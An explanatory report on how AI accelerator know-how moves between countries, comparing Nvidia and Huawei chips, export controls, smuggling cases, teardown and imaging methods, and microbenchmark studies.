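# How AI accelerator know-how crosses borders and how long a hardware lead lasts

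## What it takes to build an AI accelerator

An AI accelerator is a chip built to do the arithmetic in AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips are the best-known examples. AI companies link tens of thousands of accelerators to train a model and need more to run it, so the number and quality of accelerators a country can obtain limit what its AI companies can do.

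No country makes a leading accelerator on its own. Nvidia designs its chips largely in the United States, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. South Korean firms make most of the specialised memory, and ASML, a Dutch company, alone makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. China has companies at most of these stages, but the research group Epoch AI puts Huawei, China's leading designer, three to four years behind Nvidia. How long such a lag lasts depends largely on know-how, the knowledge needed to design, make and use accelerators.

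Some know-how is explicit, written down in specifications, code, layouts and machine settings. The rest is tacit skill, which people learn by doing and cannot fully write down. A thief can copy a file perfectly in minutes, but the file describes one product and goes out of date with it. Tacit skill spreads only when skilled people move or another team develops it through practice. That takes longer, but people can also use the skill on the next chip.

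### From specification to working cluster

Nvidia's Rubin GPU shows how the steps fit together. Nvidia says the rack built around it is in full production, and has published a good deal about what is inside it.

Building an accelerator starts with architecture, the decision about what to use the silicon for. This decision greatly affects performance. Aubrey's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* reports that Rubin has 336 billion transistors, about 60 percent more than the 208 billion in its predecessor, Blackwell, yet its peak speed at low-precision training arithmetic is 3.5 times higher. One kind of high-precision arithmetic, used in scientific simulations, got slower, falling from 40 trillion operations a second to 33 trillion. Nvidia had analysed working simulation programs and concluded that extra capacity for it would mostly sit idle, waiting for data. Rivals can read the outcome of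 such decisions in a brochure, but to make the next decision well they would need the measurements and the discarded alternatives, which stay in Nvidia's internal documents and in its architects' heads.

Engineers then turn the specification into hardware code, which describes in a language such as Verilog what each block of the chip does on every clock cycle. They also write test programs to check the code. Nearly all of this knowledge is explicit, and there is a lot of it. *ChipNeMo* (Liu, Ene and colleagues, 2023) describes how Nvidia trained a language model on its own chip-design archive, which came to 23.1 billion tokens, or word fragments, after filtering. About half was design source code, and the rest was documentation, bug records, test material and other files.

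Liu and colleagues' results bear on whether an archive like that contains what the engineers know, though they were not studying that question. On 94 multiple-choice questions about Nvidia's designs, the open model they started from scored 52 percent, GPT-4 scored 58, and the version trained on the archive scored 77, so the documents clearly hold a good deal that an outsider lacks. The team also built a search tool over the design documents, and it did worse on questions whose answers were not contained in a single passage. They remark that engineers' real questions are more like these. The experiment used 2023 search software and cannot show whether the missing context was in another file or in a colleague's memory. It does suggest that someone with the whole archive would still have trouble without anyone to ask.

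The next step is physical layout. Electronic design automation (EDA) software, sold by a few firms such as the American companies Synopsys and Cadence, turns the code into a list of circuits and then into the shapes that a factory will print. Designers also need a process design kit (PDK), the files in which a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs, describes what its process can make. The finished layout specifies every wire, but it fits only the process it was drawn for. The skill of producing a layout in which every signal arrives on time and the chip stays within its power limit lies partly with the engineers and partly in the scripts they write for their tools. Some of those tools are used only inside the company that made them. GPT-4 scored close to zero at writing scripts for one such tool at Nvidia, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the tool being proprietary.

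TSMC then has to manufacture the chip. Its process for Rubin fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. Even if the whole chip were that dense, its 336 billion transistors would cover 1,500 square millimetres. A single die (one piece of processed silicon) cannot be much larger than 850 square millimetres, so Rubin has two compute dies. Making each die takes hundreds of steps on dozens of different machines, as IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* describes. Each step adds material to the silicon wafer or removes it.

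A foundry writes down its recipe for every step. How to get the defects out of so long a process is much harder to write down, and the reward for knowing it is steep. In the simplest model the yield, or share of dies that work, is

Y = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. Suppose D is 0.2 per square centimetre, a figure chosen only for illustration. A die of 400 square millimetres then works 45 percent of the time, and one of 665 square millimetres only 26 percent. Halve the defects and the larger die climbs to 51 percent. The two sizes are real ones: Huawei went from a pair of dies of about 665 square millimetres in its best 2025 accelerator to a pair of about 400 in the 2026 model, and Epoch AI thinks the likely reason is yield on a less mature Chinese process.

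D falls as engineers run wafers, find out what went wrong and adjust, so this knowledge builds up where the chips are made. CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* cites the clustering of know-how, rising costs and economies of scale as reasons why only a few firms can make state-of-the-art chips at a profit. Toolmakers hold a separate body of knowledge. A foundry does not learn how to build an ASML lithography machine by running one, and ASML itself needed 17 years and €6 billion of research to bring extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography to market, according to IAPS.

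The compute dies need fast memory beside them to keep them supplied with data. Each Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM4, the latest generation of high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory dies. SK Hynix, Samsung and the American firm Micron are the leading makers. The industry body JEDEC publishes the standard for how this memory must behave, so the standard is open to anyone. The method of thinning, stacking and connecting the dies without ruining them belongs to the memory makers and depends on both recipes and practice.

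Packaging joins the dies and memory stacks on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon dense with copper wiring, which carries thousands of connections between them. TSMC does this work for Nvidia too. Mistakes are expensive, since one failed package can waste several good dies and all the memory around them. As in the foundry, written procedures cover only part of the work, and the rest comes from production experience. But some packaging know-how has reached China lawfully. Wilcox (2026), in *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach*, reports that Tongfu Microelectronics, a large Chinese packaging company, holds a permanent, royalty-free licence to intellectual property from the American chip designer AMD. The licence dates from 2016, years before the United States restricted such technology.

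A finished accelerator still has to work with other accelerators. Nvidia's rack holds 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Nvidia CPUs. NVLink switches give each GPU 3.6 terabytes a second of bandwidth to the others, and other network links join the racks into a cluster. Nvidia designs the switches, network cards and rack together with the GPU, and keeps the design files. It credits Taiwan's server makers and other suppliers with building the systems at scale, so those companies presumably have much of the practical skill of assembling and cooling them.

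In a large cluster, the processors spend part of their time waiting for data, and good software reduces that time. The manuals for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, are public. Knowledge of how to get the most out of a given chip is less so, and Nvidia's engineers share it with programmers at the AI companies that use the chips. Aubrey notes that code tuned for Blackwell carries over to Rubin, which means this knowledge accumulates from one chip generation to the next. Huawei has to build up equivalent knowledge around its own software, CANN, which Epoch AI judges far less mature.

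### Smuggled chips and know-how

Much of the news about accelerators reaching China concerns finished hardware. US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China. One of the three pleaded guilty in October 2026, while the co-founder denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). In Taiwan, prosecutors charged nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chip, 74 of which got out. They allege false paperwork but no technical breach (Stan, *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China*, 2026).

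Servers like these add computing power, which matters a great deal, and supply samples for study. But the buyer does not learn how to do any of the steps above, and has to smuggle again when the hardware falls behind. Programmers do get practice with CUDA, but that probably ties them to Nvidia more than it helps Huawei. The same is true of chips that China buys legally.

Components are a harder case, because a smuggled part can end up inside a Chinese product. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, about 510,000 of which will contain foreign memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled. Judging Chinese know-how by the number of Chinese accelerators would therefore overrate it.

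### Channels, controls and the questions to ask

Know-how reaches other countries through several channels, each giving access to a different part of the chain. In a teardown, a rival takes a finished product apart and images its dies to learn how it was built. An insider or a hacker can steal design files, which hold explicit knowledge about one chip. A company can hire engineers who did the work elsewhere and bring their tacit knowledge with them. Suppliers can sell or license design tools, ready-made circuit designs and software, often legally. A designer barred from using a foreign foundry can order through a front company and so benefit from manufacturing skill that nobody in its own country has. Employees of a foundry, a memory maker or a toolmaker, or of their suppliers, can leak the manufacturing process.

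US export controls now cover most of the supply chain, but they were added piece by piece. In 2019 the first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to block sales of EUV machines to China. In 2020 the Commerce Department extended its controls to foundries, covering any firm that used American technology to make chips for Huawei, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). In October 2022 the department restricted accelerators at least as capable as Nvidia's A100 and a much wider range of chipmaking machines, and a year later it tightened the limits to catch chips that Nvidia had modified to fall just below them. It added HBM and advanced packaging equipment in December 2024. A broad licence requirement for design software lasted only from May to July 2025. The US has also loosened some controls. McGuire's *China’s AI Chip Deficit*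 describes the December 2025 decision to approve sales of Nvidia's H200, a far stronger chip than any that China could previously buy. The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, adds licence requirements for five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, and leaves foundries fewer ways to clear orders from chip designers without US approval, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The controls on know-how still have gaps. In 2025 the Congressional Research Service listed older manufacturing technology, open-source technology and training for Chinese staff among the things still open to China.

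Judging a transfer means answering four questions. What crossed the border (a finished chip, a component, a file, a person's skill, or the use of somebody else's factory)? By which channel did it cross, and how good is the evidence for that? How much time did it save over what the follower would have needed anyway? What still limits the follower? The last question is easy to forget when a theft makes the news. A company with a perfect copy of Rubin's layout would still need a foundry that can make the chip, a supplier of HBM4, and a packaging line that can join the chip to the memory.

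## Measuring how far behind a follower is

An analyst can measure Nvidia's lead over Huawei in years, or by comparing the speed of the two companies' best chips, the price of that speed, the computing power each company produces in a year, or the work the chips do in practice. These measures give very different results. In Epoch AI's figures for 2026, Nvidia is 26 times ahead on one of them and level with Huawei on another.

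The table below compares Huawei's Ascend 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, with Nvidia's B300, the strongest chip of the Blackwell generation. FP4 is arithmetic on numbers stored in 4 bits, and FP8 uses 8 bits. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can process more of them per second. One petaflops is a quadrillion operations a second, and an H100-equivalent is the rated computing power of one Nvidia H100.

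| Measure (Epoch AI, 2026) | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 speed per chip | 2 petaflops | 13.5 petaflops | 6.75 times |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | 4 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 2 times |
| FP4 speed per dollar | 0.10 teraflops | 0.34 teraflops | 3.4 times |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 0.2 GB/s | 0.2 GB/s | none |
| Accelerators made in the year | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 times |
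| Total output in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million | 26 times |

### Comparing two chips

Part of the 6.75 ratio comes from die size. Huawei made the 950's two compute dies small, probably to improve yield, and Nvidia's two have about twice their area. The remaining factor of about three comes from denser transistors, the design of the arithmetic units, clock speed and power. The ratio therefore reflects both Nvidia's design know-how and TSMC's manufacturing know-how.

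Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor, matters most when a model is generating its answer, because the chip has to read the model's weights again for each new word. If the weights on a chip take up 100 gigabytes, it can read them 40 times a second at 4 terabytes a second and 80 times at 8, however fast its arithmetic is. Operators usually serve many users in one pass, so each reading of the weights produces words for all of them, and arithmetic speed matters again. The B300's advantage is therefore nearer to 2 times when bandwidth is the limit and nearer to 6.75 times when arithmetic is.

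An analyst can measure Huawei's lag by finding the older Nvidia chip that its new chip matches. The usual comparison is with the H100, which first shipped in 2022. The H100 does almost 2 petaflops in FP8 and Huawei's 950DT does 1, so Huawei has still not matched it after four years. The 950DT's memory bandwidth is 4 terabytes a second, above the H100's 3.3 but well below the 8 that Nvidia reached in late 2024, so the lag in bandwidth is two to four years. For FP4 support, the lag is under two years. Nvidia introduced the format with Blackwell in late 2024, and by early 2026 Huawei was mass-producing the 950PR, which has the same compute die as the 950DT. Huawei may have caught up faster on FP4 because a designer can add a number format without a better factory.

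### How a lag becomes a ratio

Suppose the leader's chips get faster by a factor g every year, and the follower ships today what the leader shipped L years ago. The leader's advantage today is then

R = g^L

If the performance ratio R between Nvidia's and Huawei's chips is 6.75 and the lag L is four years, Nvidia's yearly improvement factor g is the fourth root of 6.75, or about 1.6. Epoch AI expects the ratio to reach 17.5 in 2027, based on 35 petaflops in FP4 for Nvidia's Rubin and 2 for Huawei's 950. A four-year lag then implies a g of about 2.0. Huawei could therefore stay four years behind while the ratio more than doubled, because Nvidia was improving faster.

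The formula can also be solved for the lag, giving L = ln R / ln g. The memory bandwidth of Nvidia's accelerators grew from 3.3 terabytes a second in 2022 to 8 in 2025, or about 34 percent a year. At that pace, a ratio of 2 means a lag of 2.4 years. If bandwidth had improved by 60 percent a year, the same ratio would mean a lag of only a year and a half. A small ratio can therefore mean a fairly long lag if the leader is improving slowly.

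In practice, the ratio jumps whenever one side launches a chip. The 17.5 compares a new Nvidia chip with a Huawei chip from the year before. In September 2026 Huawei said it would launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), from the hardware news site ServerNews, gives FP4 speeds of 4 petaflops for the 960DT and 8 for the 960PR. If both launch on time, Rubin's advantage drops to 8.75 and then to 4.4, though the 960PR has only a quarter of the 960DT's memory bandwidth.

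### Cost and total output

The cost figures are the least certain in the table. Epoch AI had no authoritative price for the 950DT and assumed $20,000, against roughly $40,000 for a B300. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has since reportedly ordered 160,000 of the chips for an estimated $2.56 billion, or $16,000 each, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026). At that price, Huawei would be 25 percent ahead on bandwidth per dollar, and Nvidia's advantage in FP4 per dollar would shrink from 3.4 times to 2.7 times. But the low price may reflect subsidies more than low production costs. Blablová and Rahman's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (2025) cites reported yields below 50 percent at SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's chips, against 90 percent at TSMC, and says that chips made at such yields need state support.

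Epoch AI estimates Huawei's total output from how many chips of each type it can make with the memory available to it. The median estimates for 2026 are 750,000 of the 950PR, 320,000 of the 950DT and 430,000 of the older 910C. Epoch AI converts these into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's FP8 speed by the H100's, but it uses 16-bit speeds for the 910C, which has no native FP8. Either kind of 950 then counts as about 0.5 of an H100. A 910C counts as about 0.76, based on Blablová and Rahman's figure of 752 teraflops. Together the chips come to roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents, close to Epoch AI's total of 880,000.

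Nvidia makes 3.9 times as many chips, and its average chip counts for 6.6 times as much. The two multiply to 26.

Market data give some support to the unit numbers. The research firm IDC counted about 812,000 Huawei accelerators shipped in China in 2025, according to 腾讯科技's *华为“韬定律”新进展* (2026), and Epoch AI estimates 800,000 for that year. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) reports that IDC counted 572,000 in the first half of 2026, so Huawei would need about 930,000 in the second half to reach 1.5 million. That is a steep rise, though the 950DT was only due to ship at the end of the year.

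An error of a few hundred thousand chips in Huawei's total would hardly change how far it trails Nvidia. In December 2025 McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, assumed a 2025 total of 800,000 Ascend chips, a deliberately high figure that was double the highest public estimate. That figure now looks about right, and even with it he put Huawei at 5 percent of Nvidia's computing output in 2025 and 4 percent in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is just under 4 percent, and no more than 6 percent at the extremes of its ranges.

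### Performance in use

All of these figures use rated speeds. The best-known practical test comes from DeepSeek, which found that the 910C performs about 60 percent as well as an H100, compared with the 76 percent that their rated speeds suggest.

That 60 percent is ambiguous because an H100 does not reach its theoretical maximum speed either. Blablová and Rahman cite tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which it reached 700 to 750 teraflops out of 989. They take DeepSeek's result as 60 percent of the 989, which would mean that the 910C achieved 593 teraflops, or about 80 percent of its own maximum, a higher fraction than the H100 reached. If DeepSeek meant 60 percent of what an H100 delivers in practice, the 910C achieved at most 450 teraflops, no more than 60 percent of its maximum. The two readings lead to opposite conclusions about how well Huawei's software uses the chip.

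Performance in large clusters is even harder to compare. Huawei says its new interconnect raises the share of peak speed that a model achieves on 100,000 chips from 20 percent to 35 percent (李, 2026, *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*). If so, the same chips would do 75 percent more work. But Epoch AI notes that Huawei does not publish the network measurements needed to judge its largest systems. It also expects Nvidia's more mature software to make the gap wider in practice than on paper.

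Huawei can also claim a lead by comparing whole systems. Its CloudMatrix links 384 of its 910C chips for a total of about 290 petaflops of 16-bit arithmetic, compared with 180 for Nvidia's rack of 72 B300s. But CloudMatrix uses more than five times as many chips and fills 16 racks, so the comparison is good evidence of Huawei's networking skill but a poor measure of its chips.

### Is the gap closing?

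In July 2025 Blablová and Rahman, writing for Epoch AI, found that Chinese hardware was catching up in its specifications. Western chips had been about ten times faster in 2018 and were now three times faster. In December 2025 McGuire found a fivefold gap and projected that it would grow to seventeenfold by the second half of 2027.

Some of the disagreement comes from the number format. Blablová and Rahman compared 16-bit speeds, which are 2,250 teraflops for Nvidia's B200 and 752 for the 910C, a ratio of about three. McGuire used total processing performance, the measure in US export rules, which multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number. The 910C scores about 12,000. The B300 is unusually fast in FP4, a 4-bit format, and Epoch AI's figure for its FP4 speed gives a score of 54,000, 4.5 times the 910C's. That would account for most of the difference between three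 and five.

The dates matter more. McGuire's figure of seventeen is a forecast based on the roadmaps that both companies published in 2025, and Huawei has since brought the 960DT forward by nine months. Blablová and Rahman used past data, and their result depends heavily on starting in 2018. In 2019 Huawei released the Ascend 910A, with 256 teraflops against 125 for Nvidia's V100. After that, the gap widens in their list of leading chips. Nvidia led Huawei by a factor of 1.2 in 2020, when the A100 appeared, 2.6 in 2022 and 3 in 2024. Huawei was ahead while it could use the same foundry as its competitors. McGuire notes that only TSMC ever made the 910A, and that production stopped in 2020 when the United States cut Huawei off from the foundry.

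Comparisons of memory bandwidth have a similar problem. Blablová and Rahman report growth of 24 percent a year for Chinese chips and 13 percent for others since 2017, and suggest that parity could come with the next generation. Those rates probably describe all the chips in their data. Among the leading chips, Nvidia's bandwidth grew faster, by about 31 percent a year from the V100 to the B300, compared with 20 percent for Huawei's from the 910A to the 910C. Huawei also fell behind on speed per dollar. Its 910B matched the H100 on this measure at 16-bit precision in 2022, but two years later the B200 offered 2.2 times as much as the 910C.

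The evidence better supports a widening gap between the best chips each side has shipped, at least since 2019. The time lag has grown too. The 910B beat Nvidia's A100 two years after the A100 came out, while the 950DT still falls short of the H100's arithmetic performance four years after the H100 came out.

Huawei is quickly gaining on Nvidia by a different measure, sales within China. Nvidia's share of that market fell to 34 percent in the first half of 2026 while Huawei's reached 28 percent, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Since export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, these shares mostly reflect what Chinese companies can buy.

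### Common errors

Many claims about catching up compare what one company has announced with what another has shipped. The BR100, from the Chinese firm Biren, beat the H100 on paper in 2022, with 1,024 teraflops against 989, but Biren never made it in large numbers because export restrictions cut off its supply from TSMC. Huawei announced a system of 8,192 Ascend 950s in 2025, but the machine it exhibited in July 2026 had 1,024, according to 腾讯科技. The safest comparison uses chips that both companies have delivered to customers in quantity. If announced products have to be included, they should be included for both companies and for the same date.

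The speed ratio between two chips depends heavily on the number formats compared. A B300's FP4 speed is 18 times a 910C's 16-bit speed, but the ratio is 3.3 when both chips use 16 bits. The larger figure is fair only for a model that runs well in FP4 on the B300 and has to run in 16 bits on the 910C. The format can also determine whether a new chip looks faster or slower than its predecessor. McGuire pointed out that the Ascend 950 has a lower total processing performance than the 910C it follows, 8,000 against 12,000 on the speeds given here. Yet in FP4, which the 910C does not support natively, the 950 does 2 petaflops, or 2.7 times the older chip's 16-bit speed. A careful claim therefore gives the format and the chip being compared. The choice of measure matters as much as the result when a claim is limited to certain metrics, as when DIGITIMES (2026) reported that a chip from the Chinese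 company Iluvatar CoreX had outperformed Nvidia's H200 "on selected metrics".

Counting foreign-made parts as domestic capability is the most serious of these errors when judging know-how. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100-equivalents, or about 500,000 without the chips that use foreign memory. Excluding those chips raises Nvidia's advantage from 26 times to 46 times. Counting only chips with Chinese-made HBM, which leaves out the 950PR and its slower memory, raises it to nearly 200 times. Nvidia also depends on foreign factories, but it can keep ordering from them, while Huawei has been using up a stockpile.

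The same problem affects the processor dies. TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024, in breach of US controls, and McGuire could not establish how many 910B and 910C chips contained Chinese-made dies instead. Huawei's product announcements did not include this information. The evidence that 910Cs contained TSMC dies and South Korean memory came from teardowns.

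## What taking a chip apart reveals

Analysts who opened Huawei's 910C could recognise TSMC's dies because a finished chip contains a lot of evidence of how it was made. A rival can use the same evidence to learn from a competitor's product. The early stages of a teardown are quick and can be used to answer simple questions. The later stages cost far more and produce less reliable results.

### From the package to the floor plan

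In *IC Reverse Engineering*, a University of Florida lecture, Asadi (2021) divides reverse engineering into five steps: opening the package, removing layers, imaging, annotating the images and extracting the chip's function.

Opening the package shows how many dies it contains, how large they are and how the memory stacks connect to the processor. Foundries and memory makers often leave identifying marks on their dies, so an analyst can usually name the supplier. A cross-section of the package shows the thickness of each layer and the spacing of the connections.

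Analysts identify the process node by cutting through the die, measuring the spacing of its transistors and wires, and comparing the results with chips of known origin. This is more reliable than the maker's label, since no particular part of a "5 nm" chip measures 5 nanometres. The die's layout is visible from above. Memory appears as dense, regular grids and processor cores as repeated tiles, so analysts can count the cores and estimate how much area the designers gave to memory, arithmetic and links to other chips.

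To see the circuits, the lab has to remove one layer at a time without damaging the next. DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues (2025), in *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits*, describe how they did this across a whole chip. They started from the back and thinned the silicon to less than five micrometres. An electron microscope could then show how the manufacturer had treated each region of silicon, which helps to tell the two types of transistor apart and to find the power and ground connections. Removing the rest of the silicon destroyed the transistors, and an ion beam then wore away the wiring layer by layer. A lab therefore has to collect its evidence in the right order or sacrifice several samples. According to DiBattista and colleagues, chips at 10 nm and below are especially difficult because the layers are so thin. Nvidia's current accelerators use processes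 finer than 10 nm.

A teardown shows the result of manufacturing but very little of the process. An engineer can measure the width of a copper wire, but not the temperatures, gas mixtures and cleaning steps that let the foundry make billions of such wires without a break. Yield can't be measured either, because the sample is a die that worked. Spare cores, which designers include to rescue dies with a defect, hint at the yield but do not show how often the foundry needed them. A teardown also leaves out the architects' reasoning, the test programs and almost all the software. Labs can sometimes extract firmware, the basic software stored in a device, and Asadi lists this among the aims of the work.

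### How long the imaging takes

The number of pixels a lab has to record is

N = n × A / p²

where n is the number of layers, A the area of the die and p the width of a pixel. Take a die of 800 square millimetres, roughly the size of each of the two in Nvidia's B300, and pixels 5 nanometres wide. One layer then needs 3.2 × 10^13 pixels and fifteen layers 4.8 × 10^14. At 10 million pixels a second the job takes about a year and a half, and at 100 million about eight weeks.

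The fastest microscopes exceed both speeds. The German optics company ZEISS makes one that scans with 91 electron beams at once, and says it covers a square centimetre in about three hours at 3.5 nanometres per pixel. At that rate, about 760 million pixels a second, it could record all fifteen layers at 5 nanometres in about a week. ZEISS advertises the machine for reverse engineering, among other uses. Its figure excludes the time needed to remove layers and repeat bad images. Fifteen is also a low number of layers. In *A Sample Preparation Workflow for Delayering a 45 nm Node* (2021), Patel, Baur and colleagues reconstructed a small communications module that had 24, because the vertical connections between wiring layers count as layers too. Scanning 24 layers would take about twelve days.

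A university lab is much slower. Puschner, Moos and colleagues, in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), needed about 36 hours to image one layer of a 28 nm chip measuring 0.96 square millimetres. At that pace, one layer of an 800 square millimetre die would take more than three years, and fifteen layers would take about fifty years.

But a rival rarely needs to scan the whole die, because an accelerator consists largely of copies of one core. Nvidia's B200 has 148 cores on two dies (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2025, *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture*), so each core takes up at most 11 square millimetres. The ZEISS machine could scan fifteen layers of one core in under three hours, so scanning speed is no longer the main obstacle for a well-equipped rival. Even the university lab could do the same scan in about eight months, though a chip with features finer than 28 nm would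 need sharper images, which take longer.

### X-ray imaging

X-rays can map a chip in three dimensions without removing any layers. The sharpest method is ptychography. A narrow X-ray beam scans the sample in overlapping spots, a detector records how the rays scatter at each spot, and software calculates an image from the scattering patterns. Repeating this from many angles gives a three-dimensional map.

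In 2017 researchers at the Swiss Light Source, a synchrotron (a large machine that produces intense X-rays), mapped a 10-micrometre-wide region of an Intel chip at a resolution of 15 nanometres, according to *SLS-2*, an article on the machine's upgrade. In 2024 Tomas Aidukas and colleagues at the same facility reported in *Nature* that they had reached 4 nanometres on a piece of a commercial 7 nm-generation chip. They replaced each long exposure with a series of short ones, which let them detect and correct for a slight wobble in the beam. Collecting the data took 40 hours, and Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reported that the synchrotron's upgrade could in theory cut this to one hour.

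Even an hour per scan is far too long, because each scan covers so little of the chip. In *High-speed X-ray ptychographic tomography*, Batey, Rau and Cipiccia (2022) scanned a cube 20 micrometres on a side in just under three hours. Covering an 800 square millimetre die would take two million such scans, or almost 700 years at three hours each. The Swiss team agrees that X-ray methods lack the throughput for inspecting microchips on a large scale. In *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025) propose to speed them up by exploiting the regular structure of chips. In *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging*, Levine, Alpert and colleagues (2023) mapped part of a circuit without a synchrotron, but the circuit was made with a 130 nm process, which is many generations old. For now, X-rays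 are useful for a close look at a few transistors or memory cells.

### Why reconstruction is harder than imaging

Once a lab has the images, software has to identify millions or billions of standard cells, the small ready-made circuits from which designers build a chip's logic. Puschner and colleagues tested how well software does this as part of their research on hardware Trojans, malicious changes that someone might slip into a chip during manufacture. A rival would face a similar task.

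The team had four working chips, made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm, together with their layouts. A red team secretly changed ten cells in each layout so that it no longer matched the chip. Four changes involved filler cells, which do nothing, and six swapped one logic cell for another. The blue team then imaged the bottom layer of each chip and compared all 3.4 million cells with the altered layouts. It found every change for the three older chips. For the 28 nm chip, it missed three of the six swapped logic cells and wrongly flagged 360 unchanged cells. Dirt caused some false alarms. On the 28 nm chip, a single speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells, as Puschner explained in Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*.

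These results are good for security inspection, but they overstate what a rival could do. The blue team knew from its layout which cell to expect in every position, while a rival has to identify each one without that help. The 360 false alarms came from 1.47 million cells, a rate of 0.025 percent. At that rate, inspecting a hypothetical die with a billion cells would produce about 245,000 mistakes, and one wrong cell can change what a circuit computes.

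Better microscopes would fix only some of these errors. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same images, averaging many copies of each type of cell to remove dust and noise. In all four chips, they still found cells that do different things but look the same, or almost the same, from the back. Most of these pairs were logical opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on unchanged and one that inverts it. The 28 nm chip had markedly more lookalikes than the others. Dorschel and colleagues conclude that the problem lies mainly in the design of the cells, though they note that costlier imaging, which shows how the silicon was treated, could separate some of the pairs. Tracing the wiring inside each cell should separate more, but requires good images of additional layers.

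Wires are also hard to trace. Some structures wear away more slowly than their surroundings, leaving patches of one layer on top of the next. A wire's brightness can vary along its length, which makes it hard for software to follow. A missed break or a false join connects the wrong parts in the reconstructed circuit.

If all this succeeds, the rival has a list of cells and connections with no names or explanation. The rival has to guess at the labelled blocks, comments and hierarchy in the hardware code that Nvidia's engineers wrote. Repetition also helps here, since understanding one core explains all its copies, and an experienced designer will recognise an adder or a multiplier. But to make the chip at SMIC instead of TSMC, engineers would still have to produce a new layout and check it from the beginning.

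### Studying a chip from outside

Much of what a rival wants to know is already public. Nvidia publishes the transistor and core counts, cache sizes, memory bandwidth and number formats of its accelerators. It also documents PTX, an intermediate language for programming them, but provides no official tool for writing the native instructions that the hardware runs. AMD publishes manuals for its native instruction sets.

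Researchers fill some of the gaps with microbenchmarks, tiny programs that each time a single feature of the chip. In *Analyzing Modern NVIDIA GPU cores* (2025), Huerta, Cruz and two co-authors timed pairs of arithmetic instructions, changing only which registers (numbered storage slots) two of the inputs came from. The other inputs all came from even-numbered registers. The test took five clock cycles when the two registers were both odd-numbered, six when one was odd and one even, and seven when both were even. The pattern shows that odd and even registers sit in separate banks, and that when there are too many reads from one bank, some have to wait.

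The same team found that Nvidia leaves part of the scheduling to the compiler, the software that translates programs into native instructions. The compiler sets how many cycles the core waits for a result. When the researchers entered too short a wait, the program gave wrong answers, so the hardware was not checking whether the result was ready. In simulations this arrangement was faster and took less chip area than the textbook alternative. The researchers learned this without opening a chip package, and a rival could use the finding in its own chip.

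In *Uncovering the Memory Hierarchy of Modern NVIDIA GPUs for Accurate Simulation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), from two Chinese universities, studied caches, the small fast memories that hold recently used data. They tested the H100 and three other Nvidia GPUs, including the H20 and A800, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. In one test they loaded an item into the cache, then loaded others that competed for the same place, and timed how long it took to read the first item again. The read still took 31 cycles after three competing items but much longer after a fourth, which means that each place holds four items. They automated hundreds of such measurements, and say that for a new GPU the user only has to specify the architecture.

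Their work also gives a rough measure of how much timing experiments add to what Nvidia publishes. The team used a simulator built for an older GPU to predict how long 53 programs would run on the H20, with an average error of 37 percent. Adding Nvidia's published memory figures reduced the error to 28 percent, and adding what the team had inferred from timing reduced it to 20 percent. Much of the remaining error came from other parts of the simulator, but the team's understanding of the cache was also incomplete. After 13,500 repetitions of one experiment, they still could not work out the exact rule the cache uses to make room when one section is full. The findings have immediate uses, though mostly for Nvidia's customers. The team made one common language-model operation 10 to 12 percent faster on the H20 by placing data closer to the cores that needed it.

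Researchers tested the Blackwell generation fairly soon after the first chips appeared. In July 2025 Jarmusch, Graddon and Chandrasekaran, in *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks*, compared a Blackwell gaming chip with the H100. High-precision instructions took 64 cycles each on the gaming chip and 8 on the H100, as expected given that each gaming-chip core has 2 units for such arithmetic and each H100 core has 64. By December Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran had tested the B200, a data-centre chip. The time for one matrix multiplication instruction stayed at about 11 cycles as the matrices grew, whereas on the previous generation it rose from 32 to 128. They suggest that the new hardware spreads the work over a grid of arithmetic units instead of feeding it through in stages, but they did not measure this directly.

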